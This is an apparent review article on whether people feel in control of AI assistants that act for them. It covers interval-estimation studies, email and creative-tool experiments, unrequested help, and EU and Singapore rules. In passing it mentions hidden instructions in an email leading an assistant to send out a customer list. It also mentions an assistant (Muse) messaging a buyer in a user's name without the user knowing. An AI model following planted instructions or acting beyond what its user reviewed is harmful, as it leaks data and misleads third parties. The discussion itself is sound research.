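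The more the computer did, the longer participants judged the delay to be, which Berberian and colleagues interpret as weaker binding. Ratings of causation also fell at each step. At the first three levels, participants pressed the same button with the same effect, so the differences between these levels came from what participants had done beforehand. The third level closely resembles an approval prompt, because the computer has prepared everything and the person only presses a button.

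Estimated delay and rating were strongly correlated within each participant, averaging −0.84. But each correlation used only four points, one for each level of automation. Any two measures that change steadily with automation will correlate strongly in such a design, even if they measure different things.

Automation had no significant effect at 750 ms, which is odd because most binding experiments use delays of less than a second. Berberian and colleagues suggest that the best delay for binding depends on the task, but they offered this explanation after seeing the data. With full automation there was also no key press, so participants had to judge the delay from a light and a sound.

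### Help that stays below a threshold

Coyle and colleagues tested whether people gradually lose their sense of agency as a computer helps them more. Their 24 participants chose one of two targets and clicked it as quickly and accurately as they could. A beep followed after 150, 400 or 700 ms, and they estimated the delay. In three of the four conditions, the software pulled the pointer towards the nearest target. With the strongest pull, the pointer kept moving even if the person stopped moving the mouse.

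| Help from the computer | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| None | −16.8 ms |
| Mild | −16.3 ms |
| Medium | +9.9 ms |
| High | +4.5 ms |

Mild help made no detectable difference to binding, although participants' comments suggested that they had noticed it. The estimates rose significantly between mild and medium help, but didn't change significantly after that. Coyle and colleagues conclude that a computer may be able to help up to a point without reducing the user's sense of agency.

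The evidence for a threshold is weak, though a reliable one would be useful to designers. The overall test across the four conditions only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05), and individual results varied widely. The software also almost always identified the target the person wanted, which an assistant choosing between two project meetings can't be relied on to do.

The sense of agency may depend on whether people succeed as well as on how much help they get. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which people aimed at targets with a joystick while the computer gave them more or less control. When people missed the target, binding decreased as the computer took over more of the movement, but binding didn't follow this pattern when they hit it.

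Some studies have found that help increases the sense of agency. In a pointing task by Wen and colleagues, people felt more agency when the computer ignored their incorrect commands than when it carried out every command. Ueda and colleagues found that help increased the sense of agency at low and medium levels of automation but reduced it once automation exceeded about 90%, by which point people could no longer credit themselves with the good performance.

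### An unreliable helper

*The reliability of assistance systems modulates the sense of control and acceptability* (Vantrepotte, Chambon and Berberian, 2023) reports both of those findings, from an experiment testing whether the quality of the help matters. The 34 participants included in the analysis watched a cloud of moving dots and pressed a left or right arrow key to avoid it. In half the trials they chose the direction, and in the other half they had to press the key the system chose. A sound followed the key press, and participants estimated the delay between the two.

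On average, one of the three systems performed worse than the participants, one about as well, and one better. In half the trials the system also displayed its confidence in each direction.

Participants underestimated the delay by an average of 159 ms with the least reliable system and 127 ms with the most reliable. By this measure, they had a stronger sense of agency with the least reliable system. The effect of reliability appeared only when the system displayed its confidence. In that condition, the average underestimate was 184 ms with the least reliable system and 121 ms with the most reliable.

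Vantrepotte and colleagues think people put more mental effort into a task when they can see that they shouldn't rely on the help, and that this effort increases binding. This is plausible, but they didn't measure effort directly. They also left out ratings of agency, partly because these might have influenced how acceptable people found the system. So the experiment can't show whether participants would have said they were more in control.

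When the system didn't display its confidence, binding was stronger when the system had chosen the direction (156 ms) than when people chose freely (121 ms). This result is also hard to explain if binding measures control.

People preferred the reliable system, giving it an average satisfaction score of 74, compared with 39 for the least reliable one. A developer who tried only to maximise binding could end up with a worse assistant that users liked less.

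### Giving an instruction to a computer

In these experiments, people and computers shared a single manoeuvre or movement. *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) tested what happens when a person gives an instruction and a computer carries it out. The study adapted an experiment with pairs of people, in which one person's key press prompted the other to press a key. In that experiment, the person who acted first showed binding for the other person's action, but neither person showed it for the final outcome.

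The first study was run online, and its analysis included 35 participants. A key press caused a beep, then a synthetic voice said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square moved in that direction. In the specific condition, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the general condition, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose the direction at random.

The second study, with 47 participants in the analysis, removed the beep and replaced the square with a ghost that moved left or right and won or lost ten points. After every 18 trials, participants also rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the ghost's movement.

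| Study | Interval that participants estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Key press to beep | Shortened: binding |
| 1 | Beep to the computer's voice | No significant change |
| 1 | Voice to movement of the square | Lengthened |
| 2 | Key press to the computer's voice | −41.9 ms (p = 0.006): binding |
| 2 | Voice to movement of the ghost | +30.6 ms (p = 0.059): no significant change |

Whether the instruction was specific or general did not significantly affect binding in either study, but it had a large effect on the ratings. When participants had chosen a direction and won points, they mostly judged that they had caused the movement. After pressing the space bar, they mostly judged that they hadn't, whether the ghost won or lost points.

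Didion and colleagues conclude that people feel agency over the computer's response to their instruction but not over the final outcome, although they may later judge that they caused it. Only the second study supports the claim about the computer's response, because the first found no binding for the voice. In the second study, the voice was the next sound after the key press, like the beep in the first, so the binding may be the ordinary effect of pressing a key and hearing something, and have little to do with a computer acting on an instruction.

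The analysis also makes it hard to interpret the comparisons with zero. People tend to underestimate longer intervals more, so Didion and colleagues used a regression to remove the effect of length and analysed the remaining errors. If they fitted one regression to all the trials in a study, as seems likely, the remaining errors would average about zero, so a negative average for one interval would force a positive average elsewhere. The results are therefore better evidence of a difference between the intervals than of real shortening or lengthening, though Didion and colleagues report that the raw errors in the first study showed a similar pattern.

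That difference could also have other causes. In the second study, one interval runs from a key press to a sound, and the other from a sound to something on the screen. The experiment had no trials in which participants only watched the same events, or in which a machine moved their finger, so it can't separate the effect of giving an instruction from the effect of judging different kinds of events.

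Didion and colleagues recommend adding some friction so that users stop to think about their responsibility. They didn't test this, and people who face many approval prompts often stop reading them. They also acknowledge that their results may not apply to personal assistants. Their participants pressed arrow keys in a simple game, whereas a user who hands over a week's email can't specify every message and may not see the results for days.

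### Does binding measure agency or causation?

The name "intentional binding" implies that the effect depends on acting intentionally. Critics argue that people perceive two events as closer together in time whenever they think one caused the other, even if nobody intended anything.

Toida cites a 2012 study by Buehner that found binding when the cause was mechanical, and later studies in which voluntary and passive movements didn't always differ in binding. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* argues that the early comparisons with involuntary movement had methodological flaws, that recent studies have found comparable binding without intended actions, and that any effect of intention tends to be small. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* mentions that binding disappeared when researchers led people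 to believe that the two events had no causal connection.

*A Bayesian psychophysics model of sense of agency* explains how perceived causation could produce the effect. People's senses measure a short interval imprecisely. If they judge that one event caused the other, they combine this measurement with their expectation of how quickly an effect normally follows its cause. Suppose a person's senses register 400 ms, they expect 200 ms, and the expectation gets a quarter of the weight. Their estimate is then

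0.75 × 400 + 0.25 × 200 = 350 ms,

the same as in the earlier example of the key press. Intention plays no part in the calculation.

*Cognitive mechanisms underlying sense of agency* (2025), which Haggard co-wrote, is the best recent defence of the measure. It reviewed 75 published studies and found that people shifted both the action and its outcome more when the action was more voluntary. The shift in the outcome also depended on factors such as which sense perceived the outcome, whether it was pleasant and how long it took. However, averaging the studies would not remove any flaws in them.

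Both sides may be partly right, since perceived causation could be enough to produce some binding and voluntary action could add to it. If so, a change in binding doesn't show which of the two has changed. In the aircraft experiment, the button had the same effect at the first three levels of automation, so a simple causal account doesn't obviously explain the difference between them. Attention might explain it, because someone who has just chosen and set a heading is more involved in the task than someone who only has to press a button. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* lists attention among the possible sources of binding.

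Binding also doesn't match people's ratings of their own agency in several cases. In the ghost game, specific instructions changed the ratings but not the binding. Toida cites an earlier experiment in which having a choice also changed only the ratings. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports that binding weakens as people learn a task, although people generally rate their agency higher when they perform better.

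Intentional binding may be an especially unsuitable measure of agency when people act with computers. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* found that binding reflected the sense of agency when two people moved together, but not when a person moved with a computer. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people paired with a computer showed no binding even when they knew they had caused the tone themselves.

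Defenders of binding can reply that a feeling and a later judgement ought to differ sometimes, or there would be no point in measuring both. That is fair, but it makes the claim hard to test, because agreement with ratings can then count as support for binding and disagreement as evidence of a separate feeling. *Intentional Binding Is Driven by the Mere Presence of an Action* found no sign that binding depends on the brain's predictions about its own movements, but concluded that it was too early to say how binding relates to the sense of agency.

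### What remains if the measure fails

If binding measures perceived causation rather than the sense of agency, Coyle and colleagues' threshold for computer help would lose its support, because it rests entirely on interval estimates. There would also be no reason to think that unreliable systems strengthen the sense of agency, and the gap between feeling and judgement in the ghost game would lose one of the two measures it depends on. The experiments would still show something about when people connect an action with its effect, but not whether they feel in charge.

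The ratings would remain, as would people's preference for the reliable system. In the aircraft experiment, people took less credit for the manoeuvre as the computer did more, even when they still pressed the button. By analogy, a user who only approves a finished email may feel less responsible for it than one who decided what it should say. In the ghost game, people judged that they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction. A user might therefore feel more responsible for the result after asking "Move the budget meeting to Friday at 14:00" than after asking "Sort out my Thursday", although the game didn't test anything like this.

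The dispute matters less for assistants. Limerick and colleagues note that binding for a simple key press breaks down beyond about 650 ms, and that the measure may be less useful for long tasks. An assistant takes much longer than that to move a meeting, and handling a week's email has no single interval for people to estimate. Studies of email and creative assistants are closer to real delegation, and in those studies asking people is the practical way to find out whether they feel in control.

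## Do people feel in control of work an assistant starts or finishes for them?

An AI that drafts an email from the user's answers to a few questions can save a lot of effort but still leave the user feeling that somebody else wrote it. *Understanding and Supporting Formal Email Exchange by Answering AI-Generated Questions* (Miura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, ResQ, and compares it with two other ways of replying. ResQ turns each point in an incoming email that needs an answer into a multiple-choice question, such as whether the user would be willing to join a committee. The user ticks the answers, or adds others if none fit, and ResQ writes the reply.

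### What answering questions gains and costs

Twelve people in Japan replied to formal emails by hand, with an AI that followed an instruction they typed, and with another AI called ResQ. They answered six emails with each method, and the researchers varied the order of the methods. With either AI, participants could edit the draft or request a new one before sending a reply. Eighteen other people then rated the replies.

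After each method, participants rated how far they felt that they had written the replies themselves, which was the measure of agency, and how far they felt in control of the content. ResQ scored significantly lower than both other methods on both questions. The researchers used the Friedman test, which ranks each person's three ratings and checks whether people agree on the order. It gave χ²(2) = 22.8 for agency and 21.3 for control. With 12 people and three methods, the highest possible value is

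12 × (3 − 1) = 24,

which would mean that everybody put the methods in the same order. The participants came close to that, so the result is unusually clear for such a small sample.

In the table, *d* is the size of a difference in standard deviations.

| | ResQ compared with writing by hand | ResQ compared with typing an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Higher (*d* = 1.38) | Higher (*d* = 0.65) |
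| Workload | Lower (*d* = 1.12) | Lower (*d* = 0.81) |
| Satisfaction with the task | Higher (*d* = 2.39) | Higher (*d* = 0.72) |
| Quality, as rated by others | Higher (*d* = 1.21) | No significant difference |
| Sense of agency | Lower | Lower |
| Sense of control | Lower | Lower |
| Felt closeness to the sender | Lower | No significant difference |

Replying with ResQ was faster and easier than typing an instruction for an AI, but the emails were no better. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average quality was 4.94 for replies written by hand, 5.66 for those based on an instruction and 5.72 for ResQ, so nearly all the improvement came from using an AI at all. The gain in speed may be slightly overstated, because the researchers measured it as characters in the final reply per second, so any polite phrases the AI adds increase the measured speed.

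One participant preferred to use ResQ when time was short and another when the email was unimportant, but otherwise both would rather write their emails themselves.

Miura and colleagues also had nine people use ResQ in their own Gmail accounts for five days, and analysed interviews with eight of them, who had sent 127 replies with it. Three felt less agency and control, and one described a shift "from that of an author to that of an editor". The other five noticed no change. They said they had checked the drafts carefully, replaced words they wouldn't normally use, or been closely involved in the subject. Editing may therefore restore some sense of control, although people probably also edit more when they already care about an email.

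### Questions about the user's own idea

*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) came to a much more favourable view of questions. It describes Proactive Co-Creator, a tool developed at Google DeepMind that helps people make images, stories and videos. Before generating, the tool asks questions with several possible answers and shows its assumptions in a diagram that the user can edit. If someone asks for a cat hosting a party for a bunny, the diagram might show that the AI has added a patio. The user can delete the patio, choose the cat's breed or let the AI decide.

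Eight people from the researchers' institution, five of them in AI research and engineering, watched a ten-minute demonstration and then used the system for half an hour on a project of their choice. Afterwards they rated whether it had diminished (1), preserved (3) or augmented (5) four aspects of their experience. They also compared it with their usual AI tools, though not everyone answered every question.

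| | Average rating | More than usual tools | Same | Less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of agency | 4.09 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Control over the process | 3.89 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Ownership, the feeling that the work is one's own | 3.22 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Authorship, the willingness to claim public credit | 2.75 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

All eight participants said that the clarifying questions gave them more agency than their usual tools, which they didn't say of any other feature. One designer said the questions had revealed things "I didn't think through". Another participant felt no ownership of the result because the AI had offered options at every step, and by the end they were no longer sure it was what they had originally wanted.

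This study provides much weaker evidence than the email experiment. It had no control group, participants compared the system with other tools from memory, and people may be generous when they rate a colleague's work. Wang and Pushkarna call the findings exploratory.

They argue that people lose agency when an AI presents a finished product and leaves them to edit it, so the AI should ask its questions first. But the timing of the questions can't explain the difference between the two studies, because ResQ also asked before it wrote anything.

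What each group compared answering questions with better explains their responses. The email participants compared it with deciding for themselves what to write, whereas the creative participants compared it with using tools that fill in missing details without asking. The same question can therefore reduce control for someone who would have made the decision alone and increase it for someone whose AI would have made it for them.

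"Agency" also means different things in the two studies. Miura and colleagues asked people whether they felt they had written the reply, which is close to what Wang and Pushkarna call authorship. The Proactive Co-Creator scored 2.75 on authorship, slightly below the no-change point on the scale. The studies' results therefore differ mainly on control.

That disagreement may depend on who set the subject. ResQ took its questions from somebody else's email, while the Proactive Co-Creator took them from the user's own idea. Two participants who felt no ownership had been exploring without a clear idea or felt steered by the options, which fits this explanation. A direct test would give everyone the same questions but have only half of them first write down what they wanted.

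If the explanation is right, asking "Did you mean the budget meeting or the design meeting?" should do little harm to the user's sense of agency, because the user has already decided to move a meeting. Asking "Shall I tell her that Friday works?" before the user has read the email it answers should do more harm, because the assistant has chosen both the subject and the likely answer, and the user only has to agree.

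### Offers of help that nobody requested

An assistant that offers help unasked may also seem to imply that the user isn't coping. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) draws on management research suggesting that unrequested help from colleagues can threaten people's sense of independence and competence.

*Navigating autonomy and control in human-AI delegation* (Adam, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) examined how people respond when they hand over a task themselves and when the technology starts the handover. Diebel's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Facets of Human–AI Collaboration*, summarises what appears to be the same study. When the AI offered to take over a task unprompted, people felt a greater threat to their view of themselves and were less willing to accept its help than when they had asked for it. The effect was weaker when they believed they would keep a high level of control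 after the handover.

Three related experiments suggest when people find unrequested help most unwelcome. *The Threatening Effect of Invoked Help from Highly Competent Intelligent Agents* (Adam, Diebel and Goutier, 2023) found that unrequested help threatened the 199 software developers studied only if the AI was more competent than they were. *Proactive and Reactive Help from Intelligent Agents in Identity-Relevant Tasks* (Goutier, Diebel and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger effect when the task mattered to a person's identity.

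In the third study, *When AI-Based Agents Are Proactive* (Diebel, Goutier et al., 2024), participants imagined writing code with an assistant that helped either unasked or at their request. Unrequested help lowered their confidence in their own competence more than requested help did, and made them less satisfied with the assistant. The effect grew with participants' knowledge of AI and was absent in those who knew little about it.

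These results come from an overlapping group of researchers. They concern self-image, satisfaction and willingness to accept help, so they don't directly show whether people feel in control. Writing code is also part of a software developer's identity, while few people define themselves by how they move meetings. An offer to reschedule a budget meeting probably doesn't threaten someone's self-image, but an offer to write a teacher's comments on a pupil's work may. If such offers are threatening because the assistant is competent, better models won't solve the problem.

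People can also lose a sense of control when they aren't allowed to delegate. *A Human-in-Control Model* (Afiouni and Pinsonneault, 2026), a theoretical account of how workers adapt to AI, covers both this case and the more familiar one in which an organisation encourages delegation.

### Robots with different people in charge

People's sense of control may depend more on whether someone else is in charge than on whether a machine acts by itself. In *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025), 21 people aged 18 to 34 watched a video of a household robot, read about four ways of controlling it, and rated from 1 to 5 how much agency they would have with each. The averages below come from the researchers' statistical model.

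| Robot | Who controls it | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled by the user | User | 3.4 |
| Acts by itself as the user taught it | User | 2.5 |
| Acts by itself on the manufacturer's program | Third party | 1.5 |
| Remote-controlled by an outside professional | Third party | 1.4 |

In the model, autonomy alone lowers the rating by 0.865 and third-party involvement alone lowers it by 1.996. The two reductions don't simply add up, because the model returns 0.980 when both apply. For the manufacturer's robot the prediction is therefore

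3.365 − 0.865 − 1.996 + 0.980 ≈ 1.5.

When a third party was in charge, it made almost no difference whether the robot acted by itself. Trust made a large difference, with the predicted rating rising from 1.4 to 2.6 for a participant who trusted the outside professional.

Yang and colleagues conclude that letting users program a robot largely preserves their agency. That seems generous, since a rating of 2.5 is below the middle of the scale. The robots also differed in other ways. The user could take over the robot they had taught, while the manufacturer's robot could start chores without a command, so the ratings may partly reflect a dislike of unrequested action. Nobody in the study used any of the robots.

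Participants' preferences depended on how risky the task was. They tended to favour the two autonomous robots for watering plants and fetching the mail, but most gave first place to the robot they steered themselves when the task was preparing a snack for a child with allergies.

Setting a standing rule is a little like teaching the robot, whereas ChatGPT's "Allow low-risk actions" level is more like the manufacturer's program, because OpenAI decides what counts as low-risk. So people might feel more in control under a rule they wrote than under an equally strict one from the company. This would be easy to test with an assistant.

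### Feeling in control, having control and accepting responsibility

Most of these studies measured how people felt. Feeling in control, having control and accepting responsibility can each occur without the others, though people often assume they go together. Having control means being able to change what happens, and accepting responsibility means being prepared to answer for what happens and put it right.

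ResQ's users didn't feel in control, even though they could rewrite every word and nothing went out until they pressed the reply button. By contrast, Matt Robb presumably felt in control of Muse, but he had already given up that control through his "always allow" permission.

Reassuring wording from a company can give people false confidence that they are in control. In the study that Diebel summarises, people felt less threatened by an AI's offer because they believed they would keep control. A stop button that halts only part of a task could similarly reassure someone who has never needed it.

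People can accept responsibility without having control or feeling it. Some participants in the robot study said that deciding to buy and use a robot would make them responsible for it, even if it acted by itself or an outsider operated it. Similarly, a user might apologise to six attendees for an email they neither saw nor could have stopped, because they had chosen to connect the assistant to their mailbox.

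*The Interposition Problem*, a comment posted on the European Commission's Futurium platform, presents a harder, hypothetical case in which a user tells an assistant to "handle my inbox" and it sends a reply that commits them to a meeting or a financial arrangement. The user authorised the assistant only in general terms, but if they choose to honour the commitment, they accept responsibility for a decision they didn't make.

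Miura and colleagues cite research by Fiona Draxler and others on an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people don't feel they own AI-generated text but still declare themselves its authors.

Users can also keep control of the work but decline responsibility for it. *Blame My AI Agent* (Siegler, 2026) predicts that "I'm sorry, my AI agent didn't flag this for me" will become a common excuse. For several months, Siegler has let Muse, dots and Anthropic's Claude Duet sort his inbox. At first he also checked it himself, but he is now comfortable leaving it to them. He half-jokingly tells anyone still waiting for a reply to blame his assistant.

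Siegler still has control over what he reads, because he could open his inbox at any time. But when the assistant leaves an email out of its summary, nothing alerts him to the omission, so he has no reason to look. Blaming the assistant for a missed message may therefore be honest, but he is still partly responsible because he decided to stop checking. A log of the emails that the assistant read and classified as unimportant would at least show whether the excuse was true.

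He is much stricter about writing. He rejects every reply the assistants draft because he wants to know what they are telling people in his name. But leaving an email unanswered can also give people an impression he had no chance to approve. A client who hears nothing for two weeks may conclude that he isn't interested.

Even people who approve every email may find it hard to explain those emails later. One student in the ResQ field study had control over the replies, having read and sent them, but sometimes couldn't remember an exchange when a professor asked about it. The student found this worrying.

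### What a longer study would have to do

None of these studies followed people for weeks while an assistant acted in several of their real accounts without being asked. ResQ's field study came closest, but it lasted five days and used one account, and ResQ wrote replies only when people clicked a button. Microsoft's morning briefing ran in real mailboxes for years, but it only suggested things to do. Siegler has used several assistants for months, though he is one technology writer describing his own experience.

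A better experiment could have volunteers connect their own email, calendar and notes for eight weeks. Whenever the assistant found something useful to do, the study software would randomly choose whether the assistant suggested it, asked before doing it, or did it and reported afterwards. The third option would have to be limited to changes the user can undo and nobody else sees, such as an edit to a private note. The assistant could draft emails but not send them.

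The researchers would measure the three things separately:

- *Feeling in control.* Once a day, participants rate how far they felt in control of one randomly chosen action, and separately how good the result was. A good result with a low rating for control could be a sign of delegation regret.
- *Having control.* Once a week, without opening the log, participants say which of ten listed changes the assistant really made. They then try to find and reverse one of them.
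- *Accepting responsibility.* When something goes wrong, participants say who should put it right, and the researchers record whether they do it themselves.

Twelve participants would not be enough unless the effects were large. Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference between two options on a seven-point scale, using the usual 5% significance level. If the difference varies between people with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, they need about

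(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1.5 / 0.5)² ≈ 71 people.

With 12 people, the same calculation gives a smallest detectable difference of about 1.2 points.

An eight-week study can show changes in habit that a five-day study would miss. Siegler, for example, stopped checking only after some time. If participants' ratings of control rose over the eight weeks while their weekly test scores fell, they would be growing more comfortable as they lost track of what the assistant was doing.

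This design can't fully compare work that users start with work that the assistant starts, because the harness can't randomly assign who wants something done. The assistant could stay silent about some opportunities for a day to see whether users ask, but those who ask will be the ones who cared most. The design also wouldn't show how people feel about emails the assistant sends without being asked. Studying those would require a team or family in which everyone who might receive one had agreed to take part.

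## What do employers, correspondents and the law require?

Outside a study, nobody asks the six attendees of the budget meeting whether an assistant may read their replies. They have a stake in what it does with those replies, and so does the employer that owns the calendar. The company that runs the assistant can also change how it works. EU law settles some conflicts between these parties and the user, but its strictest rules on AI seldom cover everyday errands.

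### Who else has a say

An employer usually owns the work account and decides which assistants can connect to it. If the administrator only lets an assistant read mail, an employee can't authorise it to send any. Such limits can also protect employees. For example, a company-wide block on emailing outside addresses would still apply after an employee carelessly chose "always allow".

Employers take on legal duties along with these powers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company whose staff use an AI system on its instructions is the system's "deployer", and the individual employees are not. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, originally required deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act in July, and deployers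 now only have to take measures that support this knowledge.

Correspondents chose to write to the user, not to the company that runs the model. The campaign group Privacy International warns in *Are AI Assistants built for us or to exploit us?* that other people's personal data may leave the user's device for the company's servers.

Keeping everything on the device doesn't fully protect correspondents either. Microsoft's Recall saves images of the screen on the user's PC so the user can search them later. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* cites an April 2025 analysis by the security researcher Kevin Beaumont, who found that Recall still saved images of messages on the recipient's PC when the sender had set them to disappear.

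Providers can change what data they process, and where, through a software update or a new policy, without any action by the user. Amazon, for example, removed a setting that owners of its Echo speakers had used to stop the devices from sending data to the company. It explained that Alexa's new AI features relied on its cloud.

### One log, two readers

An activity log helps employees find mistakes, but it can also help their employer watch them. The log entry for the moved meeting records that the employee approved the email at 9:42. If the log also shows when the prompt appeared, a manager can work out that the employee took four seconds to approve it. Over several months, the log could show when someone starts work and whose messages they leave unanswered. It might also contain a request to find time for a doctor's appointment or a call with a union representative.

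The employer may have good reasons for wanting the log. If hidden instructions in an email make the assistant send out a customer list, the security staff need a record that nobody has deleted. A log with less detail would protect the employee's privacy but make it harder for both employer and employee to find errors.

European human rights law limits this kind of monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer monitored an engineer's messages on an account he had opened for work, then dismissed him for sending personal messages from it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his private life, partly because they had not established whether the employer had told him beforehand about the extent of the monitoring.

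A reasonable compromise would give the employee the full log and show security staff only which tools ran, when they ran, and which outside addresses received anything. Security staff could open the contents to investigate a specific incident, and would normally tell the employee they had done so.

### Why the human oversight rules rarely apply

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it with a button or something similar. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. Users of Muse or dots would benefit from these safeguards, but the duty covers only high-risk systems.

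An AI system is high-risk if certain EU laws require an outside safety assessment of it, or of a product that uses it as a safety component. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, such as employment, education and credit assessment. Moving meetings and answering ordinary mail are not on the list.

General-purpose assistants may still come under these rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose that a system that its provider presents as useful for almost anything counts as intended for high-risk uses too, unless the provider consistently excludes them. This applies particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes them. An assistant advertised to managers for ranking the job applications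 in their inbox would therefore probably be high-risk.

Having the manager approve each rejection wouldn't change that. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, human involvement doesn't affect a system's classification under the draft, because the law requires human oversight of systems that are already high-risk.

An employer that used an ordinary assistant to score employees from their logs could also have to meet the provider's obligations. This use would change the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one.

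The draft has no legal force and, read literally, it could cover many general-purpose assistants. The oversight duties don't apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the July amendment moved the date for the listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products is now 2 August 2028.

### Data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to ordinary mail assistants. It exempts people who handle personal data for purely private purposes, such as sorting their own family mail, but not the company that runs the assistant or an employer that uses one.

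An organisation may collect personal data only for a specified purpose and can't then use it for an incompatible one. If an employer keeps the assistant's log to investigate security incidents, it can't quietly use the log to track staff performance. The principle is harder to apply to an instruction such as "handle my inbox", because almost anything could fall within that purpose.

Correspondents also have rights. The attendee who cancelled could ask the employer for a copy of the personal data that the assistant holds about her, including a memory that she "often cancels late". The employer normally has a month to respond, though it may have to leave out material whose disclosure would harm other people's rights.

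She could also ask for the memory to be erased if, for example, the employer no longer needs it. The employer can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for a legal claim. She has these rights whatever the product's menus offer, so a valid request would oblige the organisation responsible to get the data erased even from a dot.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Rejecting a job applicant would qualify, but changing a meeting time is unlikely to. An organisation can make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. Unless that law sets its own safeguards, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the decision.

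Having a person formally make the decision may not avoid the restriction on automated decisions. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a manager who always follows the assistant's ranking of applicants may not really be making the decision.

### Should the recipient be told?

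Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with AI. The European Commission explicitly includes assistants that manage correspondence, and expects them to disclose that they are AI and whom they are acting for, such as with a label at the top of an email. A vague reference to an "assistant" or a notice in the terms and conditions is not enough.

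This duty falls on the provider, so it applies even when the user is a private person. Breaking it can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or, for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

The provider doesn't need to label a message that a person has properly reviewed and sent, such as the email about Friday if the user reads and approves it. If a standing rule lets the assistant send that email without the user's review, the attendees should see a label. But clicking "Go ahead" is weak evidence of a proper review, since few of Anthropic's testers refused even a clearly dangerous command.

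When two assistants arrange a meeting, the duty doesn't cover messages that no person sees. However, the Commission wants an assistant to tell its user when it relies on another AI system's output. If an attendee's assistant accepts Friday for her, the user's assistant should tell the user that the acceptance came from software.

Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that other software can detect, whether or not a person reviews it. This duty can apply when a system writes a new email, but not when it corrects someone's spelling. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, notes that this extension doesn't cover the duty to tell people they are interacting with AI. OpenAI launched dots in late September, too late for the extension unless the authorities treat them as part of the older ChatGPT.

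The best argument for telling recipients that an assistant wrote a message is that they act on what they read. Matt Robb's buyer came to his door because of messages Muse had written in his name. A label would have warned the buyer that Robb might not know about the appointment. Recipients may also want to avoid sharing confidential information with an assistant, or to ask for a reply from a person before they book a train.

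However, labeling everything has drawbacks. People stop noticing a warning that appears on every message, a problem the Commission calls "banner blindness". A label can also make readers suspicious of someone who decided on every point themselves and used AI only to write in a second language.

Research suggests that people think less of those they suspect or know to be using AI. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein and colleagues found that using AI-suggested replies in a chat made partners see each other as closer and more cooperative, but people gave worse ratings to partners they suspected of using them. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found in 13 experiments that people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who didn't. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the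 AI use.

These studies concern people who used AI to help with their own work, so they don't show how recipients react to an assistant that sends messages by itself. But they suggest that senders who disclose AI use are treated worse for it, which gives users a reason to approve messages unread and avoid the label.

Whether the user made the decision usually matters more to the recipient than who chose the words. A line such as "Sent by Anna's AI assistant; Anna has not read this message" would give the attendees the information they need. An email that Anna has read and approved could be sent without it. The Commission makes a similar distinction, though leaving the line out depends on Anna having read the email.

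### Official guidance for systems that act

In January 2026, Singapore published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which is guidance specifically for AI systems that can act for users. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four areas: assessing and limiting risks beforehand, making people meaningfully accountable, adding technical controls, and enabling users to take responsibility.

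Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI is more relevant to mail assistants than Article 14 because it applies whether or not the use is high-risk. It covers organisations that deploy agentic AI in Singapore, including those that use another company's product. Compliance is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their systems do. Singapore issued an updated version in May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

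The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, warned in *ICO tech futures: Agentic AI* (2026) that organisations might define their purposes for using personal data too broadly in order to allow open-ended tasks. It stressed that organisations remain responsible for the personal data that agentic systems process. The report explores future risks and is not formal guidance.

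In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. Its work includes security and how an agent proves its identity and authority to act. Common standards could eventually let a mail provider distinguish the user from the assistant, which neither the Singapore framework nor the UK report can achieve alone.

| Rule or guidance | Whom it binds | When it applies |
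|---|---|---|
| AI Act: tell people they are interacting with AI | Providers | Since 2 August 2026 |
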